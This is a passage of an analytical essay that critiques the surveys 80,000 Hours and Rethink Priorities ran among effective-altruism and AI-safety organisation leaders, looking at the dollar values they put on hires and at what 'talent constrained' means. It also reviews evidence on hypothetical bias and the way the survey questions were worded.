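| AI technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $2.5m | $3.3m |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | $1.4m | $4.0m |
| A senior AI-related security post in the US government | $2.5m | $11.8m |

80,000 Hours found these results hard to interpret because respondents had to guess what else Open Philanthropy would do with the money. Some may have assumed it would cut this year's grants for EA and the long-term future, and others that it would cut its last and least useful spending, perhaps on global health thirty years later. In the same survey, the median ratings made a fund for the long-term future 33 times as cost-effective as one for global development. A leader who agreed with those ratings would pay 33 times as much for the same AI researcher if the money came from global health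 rather than from grants for the long-term future. The question also leaves open whether the researcher is replaceable, since someone able to get a job at DeepMind might only take the place of another able applicant.

### Past hires, future hires and slow hiring

Readers soon noticed that the 2018 results seemed inconsistent with how the organisations hired. If a junior employee was worth several hundred thousand dollars and a senior one millions, the organisations should have been hiring as fast as they could. Yet together they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in the previous year, and they were rejecting applicants who looked qualified. A commenter who hired for Rethink Priorities and two other charities wrote that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning away strong candidates for senior posts. He felt short of money and managers, and would not have given up hundreds of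 thousands of dollars for a good hire. Jon Behar reported the same from The Life You Can Save, where money was "overwhelmingly the constraining factor".

Three days after announcing the results, 80000_Hours (2018) replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* that leaders had valued people they already employed. With these people, unlike a new hire, the organisation has already paid for the search and training and learned whom to trust, and many of the hires who didn't work out have left. The recap adds an example from Open Philanthropy, which in 2018 usually could not tell whether new research analysts would fit until about two months into an in-office trial, after a time-consuming application process.

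Some invented numbers show how far apart the two values can be. Suppose a good hire, once trained and trusted, is worth $900,000 over three years. Half of all searches find one, the other half end in a failed hire who costs the organisation $200,000, and every search uses up $150,000 of senior staff time. The expected value of starting a search is

½ × $900,000 − ½ × $200,000 − $150,000 = $200,000

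A leader in this position can truthfully say the last good hire was worth $900,000 and still choose not to look for another, if the managers who would run the search have a better use for their time than $200,000 worth of recruiting.

The post gives further reasons for caution. Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 staff, and hiring several people at once strains a small team. An organisation of 25 that grows by at most a fifth a year can add five people in that time. It gains a great deal if a better applicant takes one of those places, but nothing that year from the sixth-best applicant, however able. One unhappy employee can undo the work of several good ones. Managers may also need a long time to trust a newcomer with important tasks.

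In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked some of the leaders why they didn't simply offer more money. One guessed that raising salaries by 50 per cent would increase hiring by about 10 per cent and total costs by about 30 per cent, because existing staff would need the same rise. For an organisation that spends $2 million a year and hires five people, that is $600,000 a year for half an extra hire, or $1.2 million for a whole one. The leader also thought that existing staff might become 5 to 10 per cent more productive and stay longer, which would recover part of the cost. Others mentioned institutional limits on pay, or said that there were hardly any suitable people at any salary. An employer can therefore value a hire at several hundred thousand dollars and still be right not to raise salaries.

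High values are not necessarily absurd either. 80,000 Hours pointed out in its recap that GiveWell, with about 25 employees, directs some $100 million a year to charities. An employee who made its recommendations 3 per cent better would add $9 million over three years, or nearly $6 million after subtracting $1 million a year for managers' time and a $100,000 salary. This is a good argument for GiveWell, which directs about $4 million a year per employee, but it is hard to apply to an AI safety research group, whose output has no comparable price.

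The explanations show that the high figures can be consistent with slow hiring, but they also make the figures less useful. 80000_Hours wrote that the numbers were most relevant to someone with a job offer who was choosing between the job and *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. A commenter objected that the value of a seasoned employee is the wrong number for such a person, who still has to be trained and earn trust, and may turn out to be a bad fit. He thought that every new reason why hiring is a burden was another reason to donate instead. The person who wrote the survey question answered that about half of that burden has already been borne by the time of an offer, and that a donor whose money funds new hires imposes the same burden, so the two should cancel out. The commenter replied that donations can also raise salaries, pay for advertising or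 go to other organisations as grants. His argument was the stronger one, because an organisation short of managers is unlikely to spend an extra donation on more recruits. 80000_Hours added a sentence to the post saying that the numbers were inflated even for people with an offer.

Another commenter distinguished two job markets. He said organisations would take almost everybody who meets a very high standard for senior posts, such as leading a research group. For junior posts, there are more good applicants than anyone has time to manage. He suggested that employers publish the ratio, which might be twelve to one. This explains the rejected applicants well, but it does less to explain why the median for a junior hire was still $450,000, unless much of that sum was the cost of finding and training a replacement.

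The question's author explained in the same thread that he had asked about past hires because people can say what they think of an employee today. If they try to recall what they expected at the interview, they will probably substitute what they have learned since. Forecasting the value of a typical future hire also seemed difficult to him. But he conceded that the framing was "probably a mistake", because the two values are much further apart than most readers realised.

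### The genie

In its recap, 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question and invited criticism. In it, a genie offers the respondent a choice just before they make their next junior or senior hire. The genie can create an applicant from thin air who is more productive than the next-best applicant by the same percentage as the organisation's last hire seemed to be during the evaluation. Or it can distribute a sum of money among any organisations or people the respondent names. The respondent states the sum that would make the two offers equally good, counting all the benefits to the world, including those from the applicant's later career.

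The draft question fixes several faults in the old one. It concerns a future hire, whom the organisation has not yet trained. It compares that hire with the next-best applicant, which accounts for replaceability. Because the money can go anywhere, an employer that already has plenty has no reason to name an enormous sum. Both offers are gains, which avoids the problem that people often value losses and gains differently.

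Some of the old problems remain in a new form. To judge how good the imaginary applicant is, respondents must remember how much better than the runner-up their last hire seemed before the hire started work. In 2018 the question's author had avoided asking for this kind of memory because he thought it unreliable. The percentage then has to be converted into a value, and as the example of candidates A and B showed, 36 per cent more output can mean five times the value-add or less than double. Respondents must also guess what the displaced runner-up will do, and what the new person will achieve over a lifetime.

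Letting leaders choose who receives the money also makes their answers harder to compare. Two leaders who agree completely about an applicant may still name sums that differ tenfold, if one knows of a charity that would use money ten times as well as the other's choice. For a donor who shares a particular leader's opinion of charities, that leader's sum is the right one. An average over all the leaders mixes their opinions of hires with their opinions of charities, and nobody can separate these without asking each leader where the money would go.

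80,000 Hours acknowledged that more convoluted questions are harder to answer by intuition. Behar urged it to drop both the genie and the old question. He thought people struggled with them because they didn't match any decision employers make, and he asked who would act differently after learning the answer. He proposed asking organisations how hard they find it to fill posts, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how their pay compares with what their staff could earn elsewhere. Employers can answer these questions from experience, and outsiders can check some of the answers. But pay is a poor measure of a hire's value for the reasons the leaders gave in 2017, and a difficulty rating of 4 doesn't help anyone choose between a job and a donation.

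As a compromise, Rethink Priorities gave each counterfactual its own short question in 2024, but respondents still found these hard. In the questions about the second choice and the empty post, the compensation apparently goes to the employer again, so easy fundraising could still inflate the answers. The money goes to a major funder only in the question about the movement.

Employers actually face one of these counterfactuals when their first choice turns the job down. Some then hire their second choice, some reopen the search, and some leave the post empty for a year. Organisers could ask what happened the last time, and how the person who took the job turned out. The answers would not give a price, but they would show how often losing an applicant leaves the post empty and how often it leads to a slightly different hire. In the 2024 survey, the choice between those two outcomes alone changed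 the value of a hire by a factor of three.

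## Why answers about imaginary money can mislead

A leader who says it would take $3 million to make up for losing a colleague for three years has no past decision to go by, because nobody has ever made them such an offer. Most employers can, however, remember what happened when an applicant turned them down. To name a sum, the leader has to pick a typical hire from memory, imagine the organisation without that person, estimate how much less good it would do, and work out how much money would do the same amount of good. 80,000 Hours had the impression that most respondents, few of whom worked on AI safety, spent "a couple of minutes" on this.

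In its 2019 recap, 80,000 Hours pointed out that a leader can easily picture losing a colleague but not all the ways the others would adjust, much as people overestimate how unhappy a bad event will make them. It is also hard to think of good uses for extra money on the spot, and leaders may forget that a departure frees some of a manager's time. All three mistakes raise the sum they name. Leaders may also name too low a sum, because they overlook that a junior employee may grow into a manager who can hire more people or because naming a huge sum feels awkward. On balance, 80,000 Hours thought that mistakes had probably pushed the figures up.

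It also distinguished two ways a leader's answer could be wrong. A leader who says $3 million might accept $1 million if somebody actually offered it. Or the leader might really refuse anything below $3 million, even though the colleague does less good than that money would. Experiments that compare stated amounts with real payments can detect only the first mistake.

### Stated and real payments

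Economists measure hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they, or a similar group, actually pay. Many meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies, have found that people overstate what they would pay. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, found that people overstate it by a factor of about three on average.

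That average comes from a very uneven distribution. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method for the imaginary and the real payment. The median ratio of imaginary to real payments was 1.35, but a few extreme results, one of them above 25, pulled the mean up to 2.60. One answer near $100 million also pulled up the mean in the 2017 leader survey.

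Later reviews mostly find that people say they would pay about twice what they actually pay. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered the most studies, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports its average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* gives a similar average. Kanya and colleagues (2019) calculated a pooled ratio of 1.79, with results ranging from 0.7 to 11.8. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), which left out public goods such as environmental protection, has the lowest average.

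| Review | Evidence | Stated payment ÷ real payment |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | About 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Almost 2 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | About 2 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21 |

Even the "real" payments took place in experiments, so the gap in ordinary life may be wider. According to Crane, asking people how certain they are of their answer reduced the gap by 99 per cent, and warning them that people tend to overstate reduced it by 41 per cent. A question about certainty would be easy to add to a leader survey.

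### Accepting money and paying it

Dividing the leaders' figures by two or three would be a mistake, however, because most of the evidence above concerns what people would pay. Most of the questions about hires instead asked for *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment someone says they would take to give something up.

Willingness to accept was once thought to be exaggerated even more than willingness to pay, but on little evidence. Murphy and colleagues found only eight observations of it in List and Gallet's data. Two of these, both from one study, had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others, and that study had used different methods for the imaginary and the real amounts. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, later collected 86 comparisons from 21 studies and also traced the reputation for exaggeration to one study, probably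 the same one. Most of the comparisons showed no bias, or less than is usual when people say what they would pay. In Penn and Hu's own field experiment, people's asking prices for a container of honey were about the same whether or not the sale was real.

Hypothetical questions can also lead people to understate their price. *Downward Hypothetical Bias in the Willingness to Accept Measure for Private Goods* (Liu and Tian, 2021) reports an experiment on livestock trading in China, in which people named prices about 12 per cent lower when the sale was imaginary. Perhaps people find it easier to give something up when they are only imagining it, so buyers offer too much and sellers accept too little. If leaders are like those sellers, they would have asked for more than $3 million in a real deal. The 2018 question about what Open Philanthropy should pay for a new AI researcher is closer to the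 studies that found overstatement, although it asked leaders about spending somebody else's money.

People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers hand someone an object such as a coffee mug. People may mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They can also pay only what they have, while the compensation they ask for has no upper limit. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2018 that leaders would have given different answers if the money had had to come out of their existing budgets.

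An invented organisation shows how different. It spends $3 million over three years, and each doubling of its funding lets it do 28 per cent more good, the median answer in 2017. The good it does is then proportional to its spending to the power of 0.356, because 2^0.356 is 1.28. If losing a hire costs the organisation a share *s* of its present good, the two sums are

compensation = $3 million × ((1 + *s*)^(1/0.356) − 1)

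payment from the budget = $3 million × (1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/0.356))

| Good lost without the hire | Compensation the leader would need | Most the leader would pay from the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |
| One half | $6.4 million | $2.6 million |

This leader makes no mistakes and has no special dislike of losses, yet the first sum is well above the second, and the gap grows with the importance of the hire. One person could plausibly account for half the good an organisation does, since 80,000 Hours lists chief executives and founders among the typical senior roles. Some of the answers in the millions may therefore accurately state the compensation an employer would need, yet far exceed what it could pay.

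### Earlier figures and little time

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have recently seen. The 2018 respondents may have been anchored by the published 2017 results, which gave the value of a senior hire as a mean of $7.6 million and a median of $1.0 million. Suppose a leader would have guessed $1 million but moved halfway, in proportional terms, towards the published mean. The leader would then have written √(1 × 7.6), or $2.8 million, which is close to the 2018 median of $3.0 million. The same calculation for a junior hire gives $550,000, against an actual median of $450,000.

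The match suggests anchoring, but the spread of the answers is evidence against it. For senior hires in 2017, the 90th percentile was 38 times the 10th. If everyone had moved halfway towards the same number, that ratio would have fallen to about six in 2018, but it rose to 53. Anchoring may have affected some of the leaders, but it did not bring the group's answers closer together.

One answer can also anchor another. In all three of Rethink Priorities' questions about the value of a hire, the median respondent valued a senior hire four to five times as highly as a junior one. Leaders may believe this, or they may have multiplied one number to get the other. Asking half of them only about senior hires would help show which explanation is right.

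The inverted ratios of 2017 are the most visible effect of haste. Someone who means 10 and writes 0.1 is wrong by a factor of 100. The organiser can sometimes spot such a slip in a ratio, but a dollar figure with a missing zero looks like a sincere answer. In 2024 participants had 30 minutes for the whole survey, including questions about skills, causes, spending and outreach. Some told Rethink Priorities that they might have answered differently with more time. With little effort, the organisers could ask a few leaders to answer again a week later, without showing them their first answers, to find out whether more time would raise or lower the sums.

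### When money is cheap

Easy fundraising can greatly inflate the compensation. Consider two invented organisations, each with a researcher whose next three years would do as much good as $400,000 given to a well-run fund. The first is short of money, so an extra dollar does as much good there as in the fund. The second can raise whatever it needs, so when it receives an extra dollar, it asks its main funder for 90 cents less, and only 10 cents pays for anything new.

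| | Short of money | Raises money easily |
|---|---|---|
| Good lost without the researcher | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| New spending from an extra dollar | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Compensation, if the leader counts only that spending | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Compensation, if the leader also counts what the funder does with the 90 cents | $400,000 | $400,000 |

(The last row assumes that the funder spends the 90 cents as well as the fund would.)

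The two researchers are equally valuable, but one leader asks for $400,000 and the other for $4 million. The average, $2.2 million, is far from both answers. If the first organisation's researcher were twice as good, its leader would ask for $800,000, and a reader of the survey would still conclude that the second organisation's researcher was much better.

In 2018 leaders said that a lack of suitable people held them back more than a lack of money. This is consistent with the high sums they named, as 80,000 Hours noted, but an organisation with ordinary staff and easy access to money would also give both answers. It would be more informative to know whether the leaders who felt least short of money named the highest sums. 80,000 Hours has both sets of answers and could publish the correlation without identifying anyone.

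The leaders thought that extra money would still do the movement some good. In a second questionnaire at the 2017 forum, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good a well-informed donor would do by giving away $1 billion instead of $100 million. The median of 20 guesses was 4.5 times as much. By that estimate, the additional $900 million would do about 39 per cent as much good per dollar as the first $100 million. A leader who believed this, and remembered that surplus money can go to other organisations, would have had little reason to ask for ten times too much.

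In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked how large a one-year grant would take an organisation to the point where further spending was half as cost-effective as it was then. The median answer was $5 million. If cost-effectiveness falls in a straight line up to that point, the mean compensation for leaving a senior post empty, $1.45 million, is only about 8 per cent higher than it would be if every extra dollar were as useful as the first. So diminishing returns do little to inflate the compensation at a typical organisation. But the first extra dollar may already be worth much less there than elsewhere, as at the second invented organisation, and the 2024 answers don't measure that.

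### Do managers answer better than shoppers?

Most of the experiments concern ordinary people and small sums. The largest stated payment in the data of Murphy and colleagues was $301, about a ten-thousandth of $3 million. The bias grew with the amount in their data, but that trend can't be extended to sums in the millions, because their simplest equation predicts a real payment of more than $50 million for a stated payment of $3 million.

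Managers have some advantages over shoppers because they set hiring budgets and see what their staff achieve. Livestock traders are also used to dealing in the goods they are asked to value, and the bias in Liu and Tian's experiment was small.

Managing a hiring budget teaches managers what applicants will accept, but not how much money would make up for losing a colleague. An employer who would pay $300,000 for somebody who will accept $90,000 pays $90,000, and the higher figure is never tested. The closest real decision to giving up a colleague for money is probably a secondment, since the employer gives somebody up for a fixed period and can charge for it. The value of a hire is also unusually hard to judge. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to real payments was about 18 per cent higher for specialty goods, which take the most effort to find and compare, than for convenience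 goods. And much of the benefit of a charity's work goes to people outside it, which makes that benefit more like the public goods for which List and Gallet found a larger bias.

Studies disagree about whether students exaggerate more than other people. Murphy and colleagues found some evidence that they do, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that they exaggerate less, and Crane reports no sign in Penn and Hu's data that students were less reliable than others. The experiments are a good reason to distrust a sum that nobody has to pay or accept, but they don't show how much to adjust managers' answers.

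### Doubling the budget or the applicants

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good an organisation would do if its funding doubled, and how much more if its "quality-adjusted pool of applicants" doubled. Respondents could answer both without putting a price on a person. The unweighted averages of 18 answers were 36 per cent for funding and 48 per cent for applicants.

This question avoids several of the problems above. Both changes are gains, so respondents don't have to imagine a loss. If an organisation raises money easily, readers can see that in the low percentage it gives for funding, whereas in the compensation question its access to money inflates the apparent value of its staff. The answers also varied much less. For applicants, the 90th percentile (86 per cent) was about four times the 10th (22 per cent), compared with 38 times for the value of a senior hire.

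80,000 Hours acknowledged that the leaders may have interpreted a doubled pool of applicants in different ways. One leader might have imagined choosing the best of 100 applicants instead of the best of 50. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation better. Another leader might have imagined making two good hires instead of one, which could be worth far more but would require the money to pay both.

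The two doublings also differ in cost. Doubling a budget of $1 million costs $1 million, while doubling the applicants might take a few advertisements or years of training programmes. A donor therefore cannot conclude from 48 and 36 per cent that recruitment is the better thing to fund. The 12-point gap could itself be due to chance, which would produce one at least that large about one time in six if the two sets of answers were independent and roughly bell-shaped. 80,000 Hours treated the question as a check on the dollar figures, but it was a weak check because the same people answered both in a hurry.

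### How much correction the figures can take

80,000 Hours advised against acting on the precise sums, partly because their meaning depends on how much each distortion contributed, which nobody knows. It thought the sums were most relevant to people working at one of the organisations who were considering leaving to earn money and donate it to that employer. Even for them, a high figure might only mean that they should donate somewhere else.

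It still regarded the figures as weak evidence that some of these jobs do a great deal of good, and it had argued in 2018 that respondents consistently gave high answers.

That defence is more convincing for senior hires than for junior ones. Suppose, as a harsh test, that leaders overstated a hire's value threefold and that an extra dollar did only 28 per cent as much good as an ordinary one. The 2018 median for a senior hire then falls from $3 million to the equivalent of $280,000 in ordinary spending, which is still $93,000 for each of the three years, on top of salary if the leader remembered to subtract it. The median for a junior hire falls from $450,000 to $42,000, or $14,000 a year, and a leader who forgot to count the manager's time could easily have missed more than that.

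## Vague categories and headlines that differ from the question

Questions about which skills an employer lacks don't involve hypothetical sums of money, and leaders can answer them in seconds. But the answers depend on how each respondent interprets words like "talent", "operations" and "senior", and on how the organiser divided the list of skills.

### Four ways to be talent constrained

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), a cause has a talent gap if its key bottleneck is finding people with a specific skill set. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online guide, applies this idea to two ten-person organisations. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has been hiring for a year without finding anybody suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, only just covers its costs, and cannot afford the suitable people who have applied.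 A is *talent constrained*, meaning that a lack of suitable staff holds it back more than a lack of money, and B is funding constrained. The guide describes these concepts as "not precisely defined".

Real employers are seldom as clear-cut as A. "Nobody suitable" could mean that hardly anyone applied, or that hundreds applied and none met a very high standard. An employer may also have good applicants but nobody to manage them, or may offer much less than suitable people earn elsewhere.

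| What holds the employer back | What would help | What an able newcomer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people apply | Advertising the posts more widely | Apply |
| Many apply, but hardly any clear a high bar | More experienced applicants, or a lower bar | Gain experience first |
| Nobody has time to manage recruits | More managers | Look for a larger employer |
| The pay is too low | More money for salaries | Apply, if they can live on the salary |

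All four employers could truthfully rate themselves 3 on the 0-to-4 scale that 80,000 Hours used for talent constraints, and a newcomer who saw only the average would not know which advice to follow.

The requirements employers set can by themselves create or remove a shortage. The organisers of a 2026 training programme for generalists report, from their own experience and anecdotes, that posts outside research often attract hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the core requirements, which include knowledge of AI safety. Several people interviewed for the 2026 project on generalist staff thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks. An employer who agrees has many more suitable applicants than one who requires the knowledge in advance. One reader suspected that people who say weeks are enough have low standards.

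Commenters on the EA Forum argued in 2018 that people were available but the organisations lacked the capacity to use them. One pointed out that it would be odd for an organisation to call itself funding constrained if it couldn't use more money, yet organisations that turned away good applicants were calling themselves talent constrained. The commenter suggested "organizational capacity bottleneck" as a better name. Open Philanthropy similarly said of its own hiring that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs, but the capacity to deploy them was weak.

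Someone else had objected that part of being a talented applicant is needing little of a manager's time. By that standard, an employer with no management time to spare is short of talent, because it is short of people who need little supervision. Managers are a kind of talent too, and 20 of the 37 respondents in 2018 said their own organisation would need more of them. The objection is logically fair, but the commenters were right about how readers would understand the phrase. Someone who hears that a field lacks talent will probably apply for a junior post, and one more junior applicant is of little use to an employer whose managers are all busy.

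An employer that could fill a role by offering a higher salary is short of money as well as people, so low pay blurs the line between the two constraints. Vipul Naik suggests in an essay cited by Effective Altruism Concepts that organisations might not be paying enough. Leaders had pointed out in 2017 that raising pay for recruits often means raising it for existing staff too, but 80,000 Hours still advised employers short of people for a particular role to seriously consider offering more.

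### The retreat to specific skills

That advice comes from an article of April 2019 in which 80,000 Hours listed nine misconceptions about talent gaps and took part of the blame for them. Fields are rarely short of talent in general, it wrote, and are instead short of people with specific skills. It named four kinds of people that work on AI particularly lacked:

- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, above all those who could define a new area of research
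- operations staff able to run an academic institute or a non-profit with fewer than 50 people
- strategy and policy researchers who can break a confused question into parts that others can study
- people with the expertise and standing to work in influential government posts, who also know and care about the risks

These descriptions are much more useful than "talent" because a student can see that a good degree and a general interest in AI don't meet any of them. 80,000 Hours added that gaps often exist because the requirements are narrow, so a gap can be evidence that most people couldn't easily fill it. It estimated that a typical application process accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire would accept 3 to 30 per cent and still reject most applicants.

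The four descriptions do not include how many people the field needs, and a phrase like "field-defining work" can be interpreted in many ways. They are also somewhat at odds with a result from the year before. In 2018, leaders told 80,000 Hours that general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement most often decided whom they hired. 80,000 Hours was surprised that specific skills mattered less. Employers may use specific skills to draw up a shortlist and general ability to choose from it.

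The 2019 article does keep one definition of the old term. An organisation is talent constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking it than by earning to give. Unlike the definition in Effective Altruism Concepts, this one depends on what applicants can earn. If a job adds $120,000 of value a year beyond its salary, an engineer who could donate $150,000 a year would contribute more by staying in their present job, while a teacher who could donate $5,000 would contribute more by taking the new one. Whether the organisation is talent constrained then depends on which of them is the "typical" applicant. The definition also leaves open whether to subtract what the next-best applicant would have contributed. A commenter complained that it invited ambiguity and confusion, which seems right.

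Official surveys avoid much of this by starting from vacancies. In the UK government's Employer Skills Survey, employers report how many vacancies they have, which are hard to fill, and why. A hard-to-fill vacancy counts as a *skill-shortage vacancy* only if applicants lack the skills, qualifications or experience the job requires. An employer whose only problem is low pay has hard-to-fill vacancies but no skill shortage. An employer that hasn't advertised because it has no time to manage recruits has no vacancy to report. Employers are all answering about real posts, though they still decide what each job requires, and those requirements can be strict or lenient.

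### One popular category becomes three

In 2017, the top category on 80,000 Hours' list of scarce skills was "Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important", with 41 ticks against 33 for each of the next two. It combines three qualities, so a leader who wanted any one of them could tick it. 80,000 Hours called this description and the one for generalist researchers "frustratingly vague", and compared them to asking for really smart people.

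The category was gone from the 2018 list. Three narrower ones covered similar ground, and operations took first place with 41.

| | Own organisation | EA as a whole | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: calibration, wide knowledge, working out what matters | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| 2018: setting the right priorities | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2018: forecasting ability | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2018: broad general knowledge | 6 | 3 | 9 |
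| 2018: at least one of these three, lowest possible | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2018: at least one of these three, highest possible | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| 2018: operations | 20 | 21 | 41 |

Adding 25, 12 and 9 gives 46, which would beat operations, but that sum double-counts anyone who ticked two of the three options. A combined category would have had only 25 ticks if everyone who ticked forecasting or broad knowledge had also ticked priorities, and 46 if nobody had ticked more than one of the three. If the ticks had been independent of each other, about 18 of the 37 respondents would have ticked at least one for their own organisation (37 × (1 − 27/37 × 31/37 × 31/37)) and about 20 for the movement, or 38 in total. So demand for good judgement may have fallen a great deal or hardly at all, and it might have stayed in first place.

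The new list does not explain the rise of operations. Operations had 23 ticks in 2017 and would not have ranked first that year however the winning category was divided. The 18 categories on both lists, some slightly reworded, received 271 ticks in 2017 and 275 in 2018. The new categories therefore seem to have attracted extra ticks without shifting others to operations.

Merging categories can matter as much as splitting them. In 2017, 80,000 Hours discussed operations and administrative work together, but its list gave them separate boxes, which received 23 and 16 ticks. A single box would have received between 23 and 39, depending on how many people ticked both, and 39 would have put it second.

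80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that the results were "quite close to those from last year", although the most popular answer from 2017 was no longer an option. It also said that management had been a distant second to generalist researchers in 2017 among the needs of leaders' own organisations. But management was third, because the judgement category had tied with generalist researchers at 20. A comparison between two years should use only the categories that appear on both lists. In those categories, generalist researchers and management led in 2017 with 33 ticks each, and operations and machine learning had 23 each.

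### My organisation and the whole field

In 2017, 6 leaders wanted policy experts for their own organisation and 23 wanted them for the movement. The figures were nearly the same in 2018, at 7 and 23. Other skills show the opposite pattern. In 2018, 6 leaders said their own organisation would need more web developers and 7 wanted people extremely enthusiastic about reducing existential risk, but nobody ticked either for the movement as a whole.

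The limit of six ticks per question probably explains part of this. If six organisations each need one web developer, all six leaders can say so on the organisation question. On the field question, they must choose the whole movement's six most important needs, and web development is unlikely to be among them. The field question can therefore miss a small need that many employers share. The organisation question misses the needs of employers outside the survey, where most policy experts would work. 80,000 Hours stressed in 2019 that many important jobs are in government, academia and companies, which could absorb far more people than EA organisations. This is a good reason to ask about the whole field, even though the leaders know less about it.

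The two columns can't meaningfully be added, because the first counts leaders who need certain staff themselves and the second counts opinions about what the movement needs. Twenty leaders who each need operations staff are reporting 20 separate needs, or somewhat fewer if some work at the same organisation, whereas 23 leaders who say the movement needs policy experts are giving 23 opinions about the same need. If all 37 leaders believed that the world needed exactly ten more policy experts, the survey would record 37 ticks for ten jobs. The first column is the better guide for someone who wants to work at one of the surveyed organisations. The second is useful to people choosing a field, provided they treat it as the opinion of outsiders.

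### Senior staff and generalists

80,000 Hours reports that the senior roles that leaders typically had in mind in 2018 were Director of Operations, Director of Research, and chief executive or founder. People in some of these jobs are much harder to replace than people in others. Suppose all 27 leaders who put a value on a senior hire agreed that losing an operations director would cost $1 million and losing a founder $10 million. If 14 of them thought of an operations director and 13 of a founder, the median would be $1 million. If one of the 14 had thought of a founder instead, the median would be $10 million.

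Some of the wide spread in the real answers may therefore not come from disagreement about what people are worth. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about a typical hiring round for a senior position, again without naming a job. This wording probably excluded founders, since they do not come through hiring rounds. That could explain part of the fall in the value of a senior hire since 2018.

The junior roles of 2018 included research assistants and web developers. A web developer may have 15 years of experience, so "junior" seems to have meant a low rank in the organisation. The people interviewed in 2026 instead used "senior" for professionals with long experience outside AI safety. A lawyer who has spent 20 years in government and never run a team is senior by experience but perhaps not by rank.

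"Generalist" has changed its meaning too. The 33 ticks in 2018 were for generalist *researchers*, people who can investigate many different topics. When the organisers of the 2026 training programme wrote that AI safety is short of generalists, they meant programme managers, operators, founders and the like. The interview project of the same year used the word for people with deep expertise in operations, building organisations or managing research, and a reader objected that each of these is itself a specialism. The 2018 list would mostly have put the people these recent sources describe under operations and management, so someone who reads all three might wrongly conclude that the demand for generalists has held steady since 2018. MATS's categories of Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers have no obvious counterparts on the earlier lists.

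### A question about outreach

In 2023 Justen and colleagues published some of their survey results under the heading "What talent is AI safety most bottlenecked by?" They reported that respondents thought the field most needed more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and then promising doctoral students in machine learning. But they had asked respondents whether they would like to see more or less AI safety outreach to each group, assuming the outreach would be high quality and taking into account how hard the group is to reach.

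A leader can think that the field needs one group most and still prefer outreach to another. Suppose the same budget can bring in either one senior researcher, whose work is worth 10 units, or eight doctoral students, whose work is worth 2 units each. Outreach to students then yields 16 units and outreach to senior researchers yields 10, even though each senior researcher is worth five times as much as a student. If senior people are harder to reach, as they probably are, the ranking of outreach targets understates how badly the field needs them.

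The answers also depend on how much outreach already exists. Respondents may have put security experts first because hardly anyone had approached those experts yet. Outreach need not lead to a hire, since an organisation that talks to policymakers about AI risk usually wants them to stay in their posts and address it.

The headline is probably still right about security experts. They came first among governance specialists and joint first among technical ones, and respondents also called for them in written comments. The order of the other groups is less certain. Current policymakers came second among governance specialists and joint third among technical ones, yet they are missing from the summary's top three. The summary ranks academics in machine learning and computer science second, although they were only joint third among technical specialists and outside the top three among governance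 specialists. The three respondents who do both kinds of work could explain this, but only if they strongly preferred the academics.

The write-up prints the question under the ranking, so a careful reader can spot the difference, but people will repeat the heading. A more accurate heading, "Which groups should AI safety do more outreach to?", would have been just as short.

The 2024 survey has a milder version of the same problem. Respondents rated which skills would be "most valuable to recruit for", while respondents in 2018 said which skills they would need more of. A skill can be very valuable but already in ample supply. Philosophical training got the lowest average rating in 2024, 3.0 out of 7, and readers cannot tell whether leaders thought philosophy was of little use or thought they already had enough philosophers.

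### Ticks, ratings and forced choices

A tick-list measures how many people want something, but not how badly they want it. A leader who desperately needs a manager and would quite like an economist ticks each once. The limit of six ticks forces some prioritising, but someone with two urgent needs can still use the other four on low priorities.

Ratings can record how strongly people feel, but they allow respondents to call everything important. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked leaders to rate personal traits from 1 to 7, and every trait scored above the midpoint. Good judgement, altruism and honesty were rated particularly highly, while analytical intelligence was among the lower-rated traits. This seems to conflict with a 2018 finding, when leaders said that general mental ability was among the factors that most often decided whom they hired. But both can be true, because if nearly all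 applicants are honest, honesty will seldom decide between them, however much an employer values it. Job seekers learn more from what decides between applicants, since they already know that they should be honest. The same scale separated skills more clearly, with averages from 6.8 for leadership and strategy down to 3.0.

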